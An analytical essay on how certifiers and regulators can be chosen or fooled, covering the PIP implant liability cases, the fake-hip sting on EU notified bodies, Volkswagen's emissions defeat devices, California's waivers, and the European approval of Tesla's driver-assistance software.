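The French cases took years to reach that point. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts.

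In a separate and larger case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in February 2021. According to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court accepted 13,456 claims and rejected 6,205 from women who could not prove that they had the certified model. It upheld a provisional payment of €3,000 for each successful claimant, about €40 million in total.

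The Paris court also held TÜV liable, but only from September 2006. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of fault final but rejected both courts' start dates. The Aix court's date, April 2001, was before the fraud began, and the Paris court's was too late because the missing purchases of 2004 were already a warning. A court in Lyon then had to settle the remaining issues.

The second ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also concerns the auditors' independence. TÜV's French subsidiary had played down the faults its auditors found, including recurring problems with sterilisation and complaints, and had grown steadily closer to PIP. Two auditors had handled the financial side of the certification. TÜV denied that any of this compromised their independence.

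The PIP case is better evidence about the design of audits than about why PIP chose TÜV. One surprise inspection would probably have achieved more than TÜV's 13 visits. PIP deceived TÜV, and PIP's founder went to prison partly for that fraud, but the case doesn't show that PIP chose TÜV because it expected leniency.

It also shows how slowly liability works as a deterrent. The potential bill of €40 million far exceeds what a certifier could earn from one client, but the finding of fault became final 13 years after inspectors discovered the gel. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that German courts had rejected every claim against TÜV they had considered by the time one of the cases reached the country's highest civil court. A certifier deciding how closely to check a client's accounts would have had little reason to expect such a bill.

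### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012 reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a medical journal, invented a dangerous hip implant, the Changi TMH, and tried to get it approved. They based its large metal-on-metal design on an implant that had been recalled worldwide over safety concerns. Their file openly reported tests in which the hip released potentially toxic levels of metal ions into the body.

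The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies that then existed (the count is from a BMJ comment reposted by Schiwago, 2012). According to *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012), price quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, and the bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study.

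Some of the replies were frank. An official at the Czech body ITC said it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients", though ITC later said that it complied fully with the law. The Slovak body EVPU offered advice that the rules prohibited, and a Hungarian body said that its clients rarely, if ever, failed. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales pitch in Seoul in which ITC's Asian partner claimed more than 1,000 clients and nearly guaranteed the hip access to the European market.

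The hip received only provisional approval, in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. No auditor had visited a factory, because there was none, and a later check might have stopped the application. The 14 bodies were not a random sample, and people trying to win a client may promise more than their colleagues would deliver. The investigation therefore can't show how strict the average notified body was.

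Even if the average body is strict, a manufacturer can quickly raise its chances of approval by secretly applying to several. Suppose each body independently refuses a dangerous design 95 per cent of the time. A manufacturer that secretly applies to 14 bodies has a 51 per cent chance of approval, and one that applies to all 78 has a 98 per cent chance. These figures are too high, because real bodies do not decide independently and applications take time and money. But they show how a few lenient certifiers can undermine a system in which most are strict.

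A later sting suggests that the problem went beyond one type of implant. Lenzer (2018) reports that the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten persuaded notified bodies that netting from a bag of mandarin oranges was surgical mesh.

### What the reforms changed

Before the reforms, each country supervised its own notified bodies, and a country proud of its certification industry had little reason to be strict with it. In 2013 the Commission introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body together with its national authority. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 kept this system. The visiting team normally has one expert from the Commission and two from other countries.

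Under the new Regulation, existing bodies had to apply for designation again, pass a joint assessment and then undergo full reassessments at regular intervals. This resembles how MDSAP's regulators supervise auditors, except that notified bodies still make the final decision on most devices.

The Regulation also changed the work of the notified bodies:

- They must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so at least one such visit would have fallen within it.
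- A lead auditor should normally spend no more than three years in a row on the same manufacturer. Gujarat had a similar limit for its pollution auditors before the trial there, and their reports were still unreliable.
- For the riskiest implants, and for some devices that deliver medicines, the notified body must generally submit its review of the clinical evidence to an independent panel of experts. The panel may issue an opinion. The notified body can depart from it but has to explain why.
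- A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. It must tell a new body about earlier refusals and withdrawn applications, and notified bodies must tell one another when a manufacturer withdraws.

The last rule addresses forum shopping most directly. In the example above, cutting the number of bodies from 78 to 50 would lower the chance of approval only from 98 to 92 per cent. If the remaining bodies also refused 99 per cent of dangerous designs, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. Disclosure could reduce it much further, because the second body would know why the first had refused and could look for the same fault. A manufacturer can still ask around informally before it applies anywhere, as the reporters did with their artificial hip.

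### Fewer certifiers and long queues

The EU had 78 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. When the new Regulation took effect in May 2021, about 20 had been designated under it, and by 2025 the number had risen to about 50. Some of the decline had causes other than leniency. Britain's bodies lost their status when the country left the EU, and others merged, stopped certifying medical devices or were still waiting for a decision.

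The Regulation required new certificates for devices already on the market at a time when few bodies could issue them. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, manufacturers reported typical waits of 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before. More than half planned to drop some of their products. The association was campaigning for relief at the time, and manufacturers may not have carried out these plans. Withdrawing a device serves the Regulation's purpose if its maker cannot show that it is safe, but patients lose out when a safe device for a rare condition disappears because it sells too few units to pay for a new certificate.

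The EU responded by repeatedly extending the transition. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* explains that devices with certificates under the old rules can now stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if they meet certain conditions. The shortage of certifiers has therefore also delayed the reform's safety benefits. A device that a lenient body approved years ago may still be in use because the stricter bodies have not had time to assess it.

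### The Commission's plan to lighten the rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising its medical device rules. Its evaluation of the current rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic risk-based reviews, as Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains. Manufacturers could also rely more on clinical data from equivalent devices. Assessments would have time limits, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025).

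The PIP case offers some support for ending fixed expiry dates. After the fraud began, TÜV twice renewed its approval of PIP's quality system and issued a new design certificate in 2009, without noticing the unapproved gel. Renewals based on the manufacturer's own file are a weak check against fraud. Surprise visits and comparing PIP's purchases with its production would have been much more useful, so weakening those checks would be harder to justify.

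Time limits are riskier. They would protect manufacturers from slow certifiers, but a certifier with too few experts can meet a deadline by reviewing devices less closely. The relaxed rules on equivalent devices also deserve caution, since the fictitious hip closely resembled a device that was once on the market.

Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text before the proposal can become law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December 2026. The member states adopted their joint position on 8 December.

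TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the association of Germany's TÜV companies, welcomes parts of the member states' position but warns of fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI in medical devices. The association would rather reduce checks and fees only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Its members earn money from these checks, so they have an interest in keeping them. The idea is still reasonable if the record is based on surprise visits and reported injuries, since PIP would have had a fairly good record if judged by its announced audits.

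### Less forum shopping or only less capacity?

The loss of capacity is well documented, but the evidence that forum shopping has declined is indirect. It should have declined, because joint assessments make it harder for a very lenient body to keep operating and disclosure makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide a refusal. However, manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, and nobody has repeated the hip investigation under the new rules to see whether the answers have changed.

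The shortage may have made certifiers stricter for a while. A notified body with a waiting list loses little by turning a client away, and the studies of vehicle inspections found more leniency where stations had more competitors. If the shortage explains part of the improvement, that part could disappear as capacity recovers and notified bodies start competing for clients again.

Good enough supervision could keep competition between certifiers from making them more lenient. The EU could test this by publishing each body's refusals and withdrawn applications alongside later recalls and injuries linked to the devices it approved. It would have to compare similar devices, because a body that specialises in heart valves will have more deaths linked to its devices than one that certifies hearing aids. It could also occasionally send the same fictitious file to every notified body, as the BMJ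 and the Telegraph did with 14 of them.

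## Car approval in Europe and California's stricter rules

Carmakers, like makers of medical devices, can choose which EU country to apply in, and one approval lets them sell throughout the EU. For cars, however, public authorities make the final decision. This did not prevent the diesel scandal of 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars contained software for cheating on emissions tests. No European authority had found the software. American regulators uncovered it, including those in California, which enforces stricter emission limits than the federal government.

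### Recognition one regulation at a time

International car rules go back to a UN agreement of 1958. Member countries jointly write UN Regulations, each on one part or property of a vehicle, such as brakes, headlamps or noise. Each country chooses which regulations to apply. If one country approves a part under a regulation it applies, all other countries that apply the same regulation must accept the approval, according to *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015) from OICA, the international carmakers' association.

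Suppose country A applies the regulations on brakes and headlamps, while country B applies only the one on brakes. B has to accept A's brake approvals without repeating the tests, but it can write its own rules for headlamps. A country can therefore choose the subjects on which it relies on foreign authorities. On those subjects, it still depends on the most lenient authority, as with any mutual recognition.

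UN Regulation No. 0 extends recognition from parts to whole passenger cars. An authority can issue two kinds of approval under it, which the United Nations defines as follows:

- A universal approval certifies that the car complies with every applicable regulation on a common list, in the listed version or a later one.
- A limited approval leaves out some of these regulations or relies on earlier versions.

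Countries that apply Regulation No. 0 must accept a universal approval, but can decide whether to accept a limited one. That decision depends on the national situation, according to *UN Regulation No 0* (2022) from UNECE, the UN body that administers the agreement.

Limited approval makes this a layered scheme because a country can accept it as a baseline and require further UN Regulations as a national supplement. A 2017 proposal for the official guidance would have confirmed this, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. If a country accepted limited approvals covering 40 regulations and asked for five more, for example, the carmaker would need those five approvals but would not have to repeat the other 40. If a second country asked for the same five, the carmaker would already have the evidence.

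National supplements cause little duplicate work here because countries choose them from a shared catalogue that has an agreed test for every requirement. However, a country with a new concern must either persuade the others to write a regulation or set a national rule that no foreign approval covers. In January 2024, *UNECE Type Approval*, published by Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, also described the practical use of whole vehicle approval as limited.

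### One approval for the EU market

The EU has its own approval for whole vehicles, now under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). A new car goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to the type-approval authority of any member state.
2. A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by that authority, tests a sample car or supervises the manufacturer's own tests. UN approvals for parts such as brakes count as evidence.
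3. The authority approves the type, and the approval is valid throughout the EU.
4. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity with every car it builds to the approved design, so that buyers can register it in any member state.
5. Authorities check that cars from the factory, and cars already on the road, still match the approved type.

In the United States, unlike in Europe, no authority approves a car's safety design before sale. The manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some models after they reach the market and can order recalls. Carmakers therefore cannot look for a lenient certifier, but a dangerous design can reach customers before anyone outside the company has tested it. For emissions, however, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify each model before sale, which resembles European type approval with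 a single authority.

### How the diesel cars passed

On 18 September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. Both American and European law ban such software, which American law calls a defeat device. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The American case covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to European Sources Online.

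The European Parliament then set up an inquiry. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) describes how easily a car could recognise the European test, which took place in a laboratory with a known temperature, duration and pattern of speeds. Some manufacturers weakened the emission controls outside a narrow temperature range close to that of the test. Others weakened them once the engine had run for about the length of the test. They argued that this protected the engine, which EU law allows as an exception, but the inquiry found that technical limits rarely justified such narrow temperature ranges.

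The problem went well beyond Volkswagen. In early results from a French testing campaign, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their emission limit outside the laboratory. The Dutch authority found unusual behaviour in 16 of the 30 vehicles it examined. These results show that type approval was a poor guide to the pollution people breathed near busy roads, but they do not prove that the other manufacturers broke the law, because some may have had a valid engine-protection argument.

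The Commission and national authorities had known about the gap between laboratory and road emissions since at least 2004 or 2005. In 2013 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, discussed the possibility of defeat devices. Yet before September 2015 no authority in the EU looked for them or used any emissions test for approval other than the standard one.

A second European authority would therefore have added almost nothing, because it would have run the same test and seen the same clean exhaust. In the earlier formula for two layers, the share g of missed defects that it caught would have been close to zero, however honest and competent its staff. A different test would have been far more useful, even a crude one at an unexpected temperature. Experts told the inquiry that car software is too complex for authorities to find a defeat device just by reading it, but that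 varying the test conditions can expose suspicious behaviour.

Authorities also lacked explanations from manufacturers, because until 2016 carmakers in the EU did not have to disclose when and why their cars reduced emission controls. The EU had required this of lorry makers after American regulators found defeat devices in heavy vehicles in 1998. Commission representatives told the inquiry that they had not extended the requirement to cars because they thought defeat devices would be too expensive for cars.

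The EU added a road test from 2017, but governments weakened it before it took effect. The limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The EU raised this by a factor of 2.1 for the road test, to 168 milligrams, with a later reduction to 120. The factor was meant to reflect the uncertainty of portable measuring equipment, but Gieseke and Gerbrandy conclude that it also reflected demands for leniency from governments and carmakers. Eleven governments had opposed a stricter Commission proposal. Because an EU approval is valid throughout the EU, a country could not require new cars in its own market to meet the 80-milligram limit on the road.

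### The choice of authority and laboratory

Carmakers could choose the authority with the most flexible interpretation of the rules and the lowest fees. The inquiry recorded other reasons for their choices, including speed, specialist knowledge, language and long-standing ties with a home authority. It established that forum shopping was possible and that authorities competed for applicants, but not how often carmakers chose an authority for its leniency.

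Records of refusals would provide little information. An authority that refused an application had to tell the others, but member states disagreed about whether the carmaker could then apply elsewhere, and some asked only for a written declaration that no other authority had refused the car. Refusals were also very rare, because a carmaker that expected one would stop the process first. The medical device rules address this by requiring disclosure of withdrawn applications as well as refusals.

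Carmakers usually also chose the technical service responsible for testing, which often supervised tests in the carmaker's own laboratory. Carmakers partly owned some of these services, and other services sold them advice on getting approval. UTAC, a French technical service, told the inquiry that running extra tests on its own initiative would cost money and could endanger its commercial relationships. Authorities could challenge a carmaker's choice of technical service but seldom did.

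The Commission had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest, and the authorities and technical services denied that fees affected their independence. In the United States, manufacturers also pay certification fees, but the EPA passes the money to the Treasury and Congress decides the agency's budget, which removes much of the doubt about its independence. This arrangement resembles the central pool that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

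I doubt forum shopping explains how Volkswagen's cars were approved. All the EU's authorities relied on the same laboratory test, so even the strictest would probably have approved the cars. Dependence on carmakers better explains why nobody ran a different test despite ten years of warnings.

### Why other countries could not easily act

Only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval. The German authority came to suspect that some Fiat Chrysler vehicles contained an illegal defeat device, but Italy, which had approved them, disagreed. Germany could not override Italy, so the two countries entered a mediation procedure with the Commission. The exposure of people in Germany to these cars' emissions therefore depended on how the Italian authority interpreted the exception that allows such devices to protect the engine.

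Enforcement at home was also weak. When the inquiry reported in March 2017, no member state had fined a carmaker over the affair or withdrawn an approval. Some had never tested a car already in use. National authorities seldom took samples from production lines and mostly had technical services review the carmakers' paperwork. In the United States, the EPA tested cars from production lines and cars borrowed from private owners, choosing some at random and others because it suspected a problem.

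### The 2018 reform

The Commission had proposed new approval rules in January 2016, and Parliament called for their swift adoption in its recommendations after the inquiry, which the European Commission (2017) summarised. The EU adopted the reform in May 2018 and applied it from September 2020. Carmakers still choose their authority, but more people can now check the result:

- Each member state must test a minimum number of vehicles, set at one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. A country with 2.8 million registrations has to test 70.
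- A member state can act against non-compliant vehicles on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved them, as Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* explains.
- The Commission can test vehicles itself, in a laboratory or on the road, and order recalls across the EU.
- The Commission can fine a manufacturer or importer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.
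- Approval authorities undergo evaluation, including peer review by authorities from other countries. Technical services that falsify results face penalties, according to the European Parliament.

The second change most directly addresses the dispute between Germany and Italy. Germany could now protect its own market while the two authorities argued. The reform gives each country a second check on compliance, but it does not let a country add requirements, such as stricter limits than the EU's.

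The Commission could impose a fine of up to €300 million for a model with 10,000 non-compliant cars, but it cannot add its fine to a national penalty for the same infringement. A government that wanted to protect a domestic carmaker could in principle impose a small penalty first, which would make the European maximum a much weaker deterrent.

Little visible enforcement has followed. The Commission adopted the procedure for calculating and collecting fines only in 2022, and it does not appear to have fined any carmaker under this power. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre found no violations in its standard laboratory and road tests. One vehicle failed a durability test, which checks whether emission controls still work as a car ages, and a few pilot tests pointed to possible problems with evaporating fuel.

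The results are encouraging, probably partly because of road tests, which are harder for a car's software to detect than laboratory tests. Witnesses told the inquiry, though, that software might still detect the measuring equipment from exhaust pressure or an open boot. Volkswagen's cars also passed the standard tests of their time, so regular tests under conditions that carmakers cannot predict would be better evidence that the reform has worked.

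### California's power to go further

The United States has let California set stricter vehicle emission limits than the national ones since 1967. Howell, a federal district judge, recounts the history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. California began statewide efforts against vehicle pollution in 1957, about ten years before the federal government. In the 1960s Congress feared that state rules would become what a court later called an "anarchic patchwork", so it barred all states from setting their own emission standards but allowed California to apply for a waiver.

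California first has to determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. The EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds one of the following:

- California's determination is arbitrary.
- California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the part of federal law on vehicle emissions that, among other things, gives manufacturers enough time to develop the technology.

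The comparison covers the standards as a whole, so California may be looser than the federal government on one pollutant if it is strict enough on others. This comparison provides the guarantee that the CB Scheme for kettles lacks. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and has refused only one request in full.

Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own, provided the standards are identical and manufacturers get two years' notice. No state may write a third standard, so carmakers face at most two sets of emissions rules. Congress is now debating whether state AI laws will create the kind of patchwork that this limit prevents.

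By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimated that states following them accounted for 39.7 per cent of new cars and other light vehicles. A market of that size makes it worthwhile for carmakers to design vehicles to stricter standards, whereas a small state's market alone would not.

The arrangement has also improved the federal baseline. The first federal emission standards came largely from California. In 1988 California became the first to require on-board systems that detect faults in a car's emission controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. The courts have documented this borrowing, unlike in the case of the kettle standard.

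### California's part in exposing Volkswagen

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads, using portable equipment in the cars. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, tested the same cars in its laboratory. Two Volkswagen models met the emissions limit in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road.

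Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. CARB tested repaired cars and found that the recall had done little good. It then varied its tests to find the cause. CARB and the EPA told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015, the company admitted to using a defeat device.

California's stricter limits did not catch the fraud, because the software passed the state's laboratory test as easily as the others. If anything, a stricter limit gives a carmaker more reason to cheat. CARB helped expose the fraud because it had its own laboratory, staff willing to run an unusual test, and the power to keep new models out of a large market. A European country with the same suspicions could have run the same tests, but before the reform it could not have blocked a car that another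 member state had approved.

The American system deserves only partial credit. Both regulators had certified the cars for years, starting with the 2009 models, and might have continued if outside researchers had not tested them on the road.

### The attempt to revoke the waivers

The EPA can grant waivers under one president and withdraw them under another. It withdrew parts of a 2013 waiver in 2019 and restored them in 2022. In the meantime, Ford, Honda, BMW, Volvo and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing emissions, partly because they had already invested in cleaner cars.

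Since 2025 the Trump administration has used a more lasting way to remove California's waivers. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress repeal a federal agency's recent rules by simple majority, after which the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. In February 2025 the EPA declared three of California's waivers to be rules and sent them to Congress, including one that allowed the state to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's adviser on procedure both concluded that the Act did not cover waivers, but Congress voted for repeal, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, according to Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States*.

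In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and in July another two. The EPA (2026) said it had determined that each of the four was a rule, contrary to the text of the waivers. On 2 September Howell issued a preliminary injunction in California's favour over the four, and the administration appealed two weeks later, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*. On 4 November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote under the fast procedure, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. The case over the 2025 repeals is also still pending.

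Opponents of the waivers have a reasonable argument about greenhouse gases. Smog gathers over Los Angeles partly because of local geography and weather, so California has a special need for strict limits on the pollutants that cause it. But carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so a tonne emitted in Texas warms California as much as a tonne emitted in San Francisco. AFPM, a trade association of fuel makers that will sell less fuel if the rules succeed, argued against the 2013 waiver that California faced no extraordinary conditions from climate change compared with the rest of the country. It also argued that the state's electric car requirements would cost buyers nationwide well over $100 million. When the EPA granted the 2009 waiver, it had relied on evidence that warming worsens California's smog and threatens its water supply, coast and forests.

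Guillén (2026), in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*, reports that the EPA revoked all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles earlier in 2026, so without California's waivers carmakers would face no such limits from either California or the federal government. California's standards can make up for a weak or missing federal rule, but only while the federal government lets California keep them.

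## Tesla's driver-assistance software in Europe

EU countries must accept each other's approvals of ordinary cars, but if a car uses technology that the common rules do not yet allow, each country can decide whether to accept another country's approval until all of them vote. Tesla's driver-assistance software has been going through this procedure since April 2026, so authorities across Europe have had to decide how far to trust one country's judgement of an AI system.

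Tesla sold the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in autumn 2026. It can pull out of a parking space, change lanes, get through roundabouts and junctions, and stop at the destination. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and are still legally responsible. Cabin sensors check where drivers are looking and whether their hands are free to take over. If a driver keeps ignoring warnings, the system locks them out temporarily.

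### One approval on two legal bases

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate under a driver's supervision. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes three points on which Tesla's system departs from the existing rules:

- Except on motorways, the rules require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.
- When Tesla's software is unsure of the speed limit, it can adapt to the speed of the surrounding traffic.
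- The rules assume separate functions, such as lane keeping and cruise control, while Tesla's software handles the whole task of driving as one system.

For these departures Tesla needed Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's exemption for new technology. The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer shows a national authority that the technology is at least as safe and as clean as the current rules require.
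2. The authority grants a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and notifies the European Commission.
3. Other member states may recognise this approval, but they do not have to.
4. A committee of all member states votes on EU-wide approval, which needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.
5. If the vote succeeds, the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. The Commission then adapts the ordinary rules, which takes about two years, so that other manufacturers can use the technology too. If the vote fails, the provisional approval lapses after six months, and so does every national recognition based on it.

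Ford used Article 39 to get approval for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Unlike an ordinary type approval, a provisional approval under Article 39 is valid only in the country that grants it.

### What the Dutch authority tested

Tesla applied for approval of FSD Supervised in the Netherlands, where the vehicle authority, RDW, granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared test vehicles with the system to the newest Teslas without it. Its staff checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's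 statistical analysis.

RDW therefore did far more of its own testing than European authorities typically did before the diesel scandal. Its evidence is weakest on how ordinary owners behave. Owners could not use the system in Europe before the approval, so Tesla staff or other trained drivers presumably drove the test vehicles. They were likely more alert than a commuter who has used the system without trouble for six months. This matters because, as Traficom explains, the driver's attention is the main protection against the system's mistakes.

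The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, raised this point within a week. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked how RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use, and noted that American investigators had linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, and whether RDW knew of American investigations into missed red lights and cameras blinded by glare. Those investigations are a reason to test the European version for the same faults, but they do not show that it has them, because the American version is different.

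RDW replies that it cannot publish all the details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Other authorities can examine the technical file, but independent researchers cannot check RDW's conclusion. RDW also made that conclusion more modest, calling the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April but "at least as safe" in June, which is all that Article 39 requires.

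### How other countries used the Dutch file

The other countries put very different amounts of work into their decisions. *Tesla FSD Europe Approval Status per Country in 2026* (Mendziņš and Juurikas, 2026), written for a charging company, describes the first recognitions. The table adds three countries that took longer.

| Country | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania and Estonia | Accepted the Dutch approval without new tests | Recognised it in May |
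| Denmark | Reviewed the technical file | Recognised it on 9 June |
| Belgium | Drove another 5,000 km on Flemish roads | Recognised it on 10 June |
| Finland | Questioned RDW and Tesla about Finnish conditions | Recognised it on 10 November |
| Germany | Negotiated changes with Tesla | Has not recognised it, but supports EU approval |
| France | Opposed the system, then announced its own tests | Will vote for EU approval |

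Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that 12 member states, including the Netherlands, had approved the system by early December, most recently Italy. These decisions are much weaker evidence of safety than 12 separate assessments would be, because Lithuania and Estonia added no new information about safety, and Denmark's review could find errors in the Dutch file but not faults that RDW's tests had missed.

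The Flemish drive was a small incremental assessment. In 5,000 kilometres, testers can find out whether the car handles local signs and junctions correctly, but they can learn almost nothing about how often it crashes. Spain chose a longer process and let Tesla test the system on Spanish roads. By June, about 30 cars had covered some 80,000 kilometres without a reported incident.

Finland's review is the best example of a second authority looking for problems the first might have missed. Traficom, the Finnish authority, viewed the system positively overall and agreed that it often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it wanted to know whether drivers could take over in time on a slippery road. They first have to move their hands to a steering wheel that may already be turning. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip.

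The agency also examined overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, because Tesla's manual warns that the system does not work optimally on sharp curves. It asked whether the Dutch assessment had allowed for wear, since Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular inspections. A test on a flat Dutch road with a new car might not have answered any of these questions.

### The speed margin and the name

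The most disputed feature was a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, so that it could do 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 80. Traficom reports two justifications for it. The software sometimes misreads the limit, and the driver then needs to be able to raise the speed so that the car doesn't go too slowly. Tesla also argued that keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers were speeding. The first argument could justify a wide margin when the car misread a sign, but the setting also applied when it had read the sign correctly.

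Germany's transport ministry objected to the margin and considered the name Full Self-Driving misleading. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, reports that the minister met Tesla in September. They agreed on a 10 per cent margin, and Tesla offered to change the name. France and Sweden had also raised concerns about speeding.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the changes on 3 November. The speed margin also returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November, including a rule that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla also made the system warn inattentive drivers earlier.

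The lower margin is the clearest improvement. A car's energy in a crash rises with the square of its speed, so a car doing 120 km/h has 125 per cent more energy than one doing 80 km/h. The new setting allows at most 88 km/h on the same road, at which the car has 21 per cent more energy than at 80 km/h. The new name may make some drivers less likely to overestimate the system, but nobody has measured this effect.

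The rule about holding the wheel makes little difference in Finland, where the system cannot exceed 120 km/h on motorways and the speed limit on most other highways is 100 km/h or lower. Finland recognised the approval after the first set of changes. With either set, it is still hard to grab a moving steering wheel on an icy road at 90 km/h, although earlier warnings may help.

Tesla made these changes for all the countries that use the Dutch approval, so it did not need to maintain a separate German version. A German demand therefore became part of the baseline before Germany had recognised that approval.

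### What the safety figures cannot show

Tesla's first European safety figures cover driving in the Netherlands from 10 April to 5 June 2026. Mendziņš and Juurikas report three collisions in 7.0 million kilometres away from highways, where Tesla calls the system 1.6 times safer than its manually driven cars. On highways, Tesla reports no collisions in 16.6 million kilometres and calls the system 3.4 times safer.

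Three collisions are too few to support the first claim. If the system was 1.6 times safer, manually driven Teslas would have had about 4.8 collisions over the same distance. Even if the system made no difference, three or fewer collisions would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time. Tesla would need roughly eight times as much non-highway driving, or 55 million kilometres, to show a difference of this size reliably.

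The highway figure has a similar problem. With zero collisions in 16.6 million kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 5.5 million kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. The figure of 3.4 must also depend on some further assumption, because a simple comparison with zero collisions would make the system look infinitely safer.

Tesla counts a collision against the system only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact. If a driver takes over after a software mistake and crashes six seconds later, the collision is not counted against the system. Drivers may also switch the system off in the most difficult situations, which would make manual driving look worse.

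In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's figures cover almost the same distance and include three collisions, so RDW apparently did not consider these collisions relevant. On 1 December, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that RDW had recorded no incidents that required it to intervene. That is reassuring about obvious failures, but it is little help in judging whether the system is safer than a human driver.

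It is even weaker evidence about deaths. If ordinary cars have one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres, a system five times as dangerous would average 0.6 fatal crashes in 24 million kilometres, with a 55 per cent chance of none.

A separate dispute concerns statistics that Tesla had published and then gave to regulators. Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted were critical of them, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). The Dutch minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had done extensive testing of its own. Both sides could be right if the statistics were misleading but had little influence on RDW's decision.

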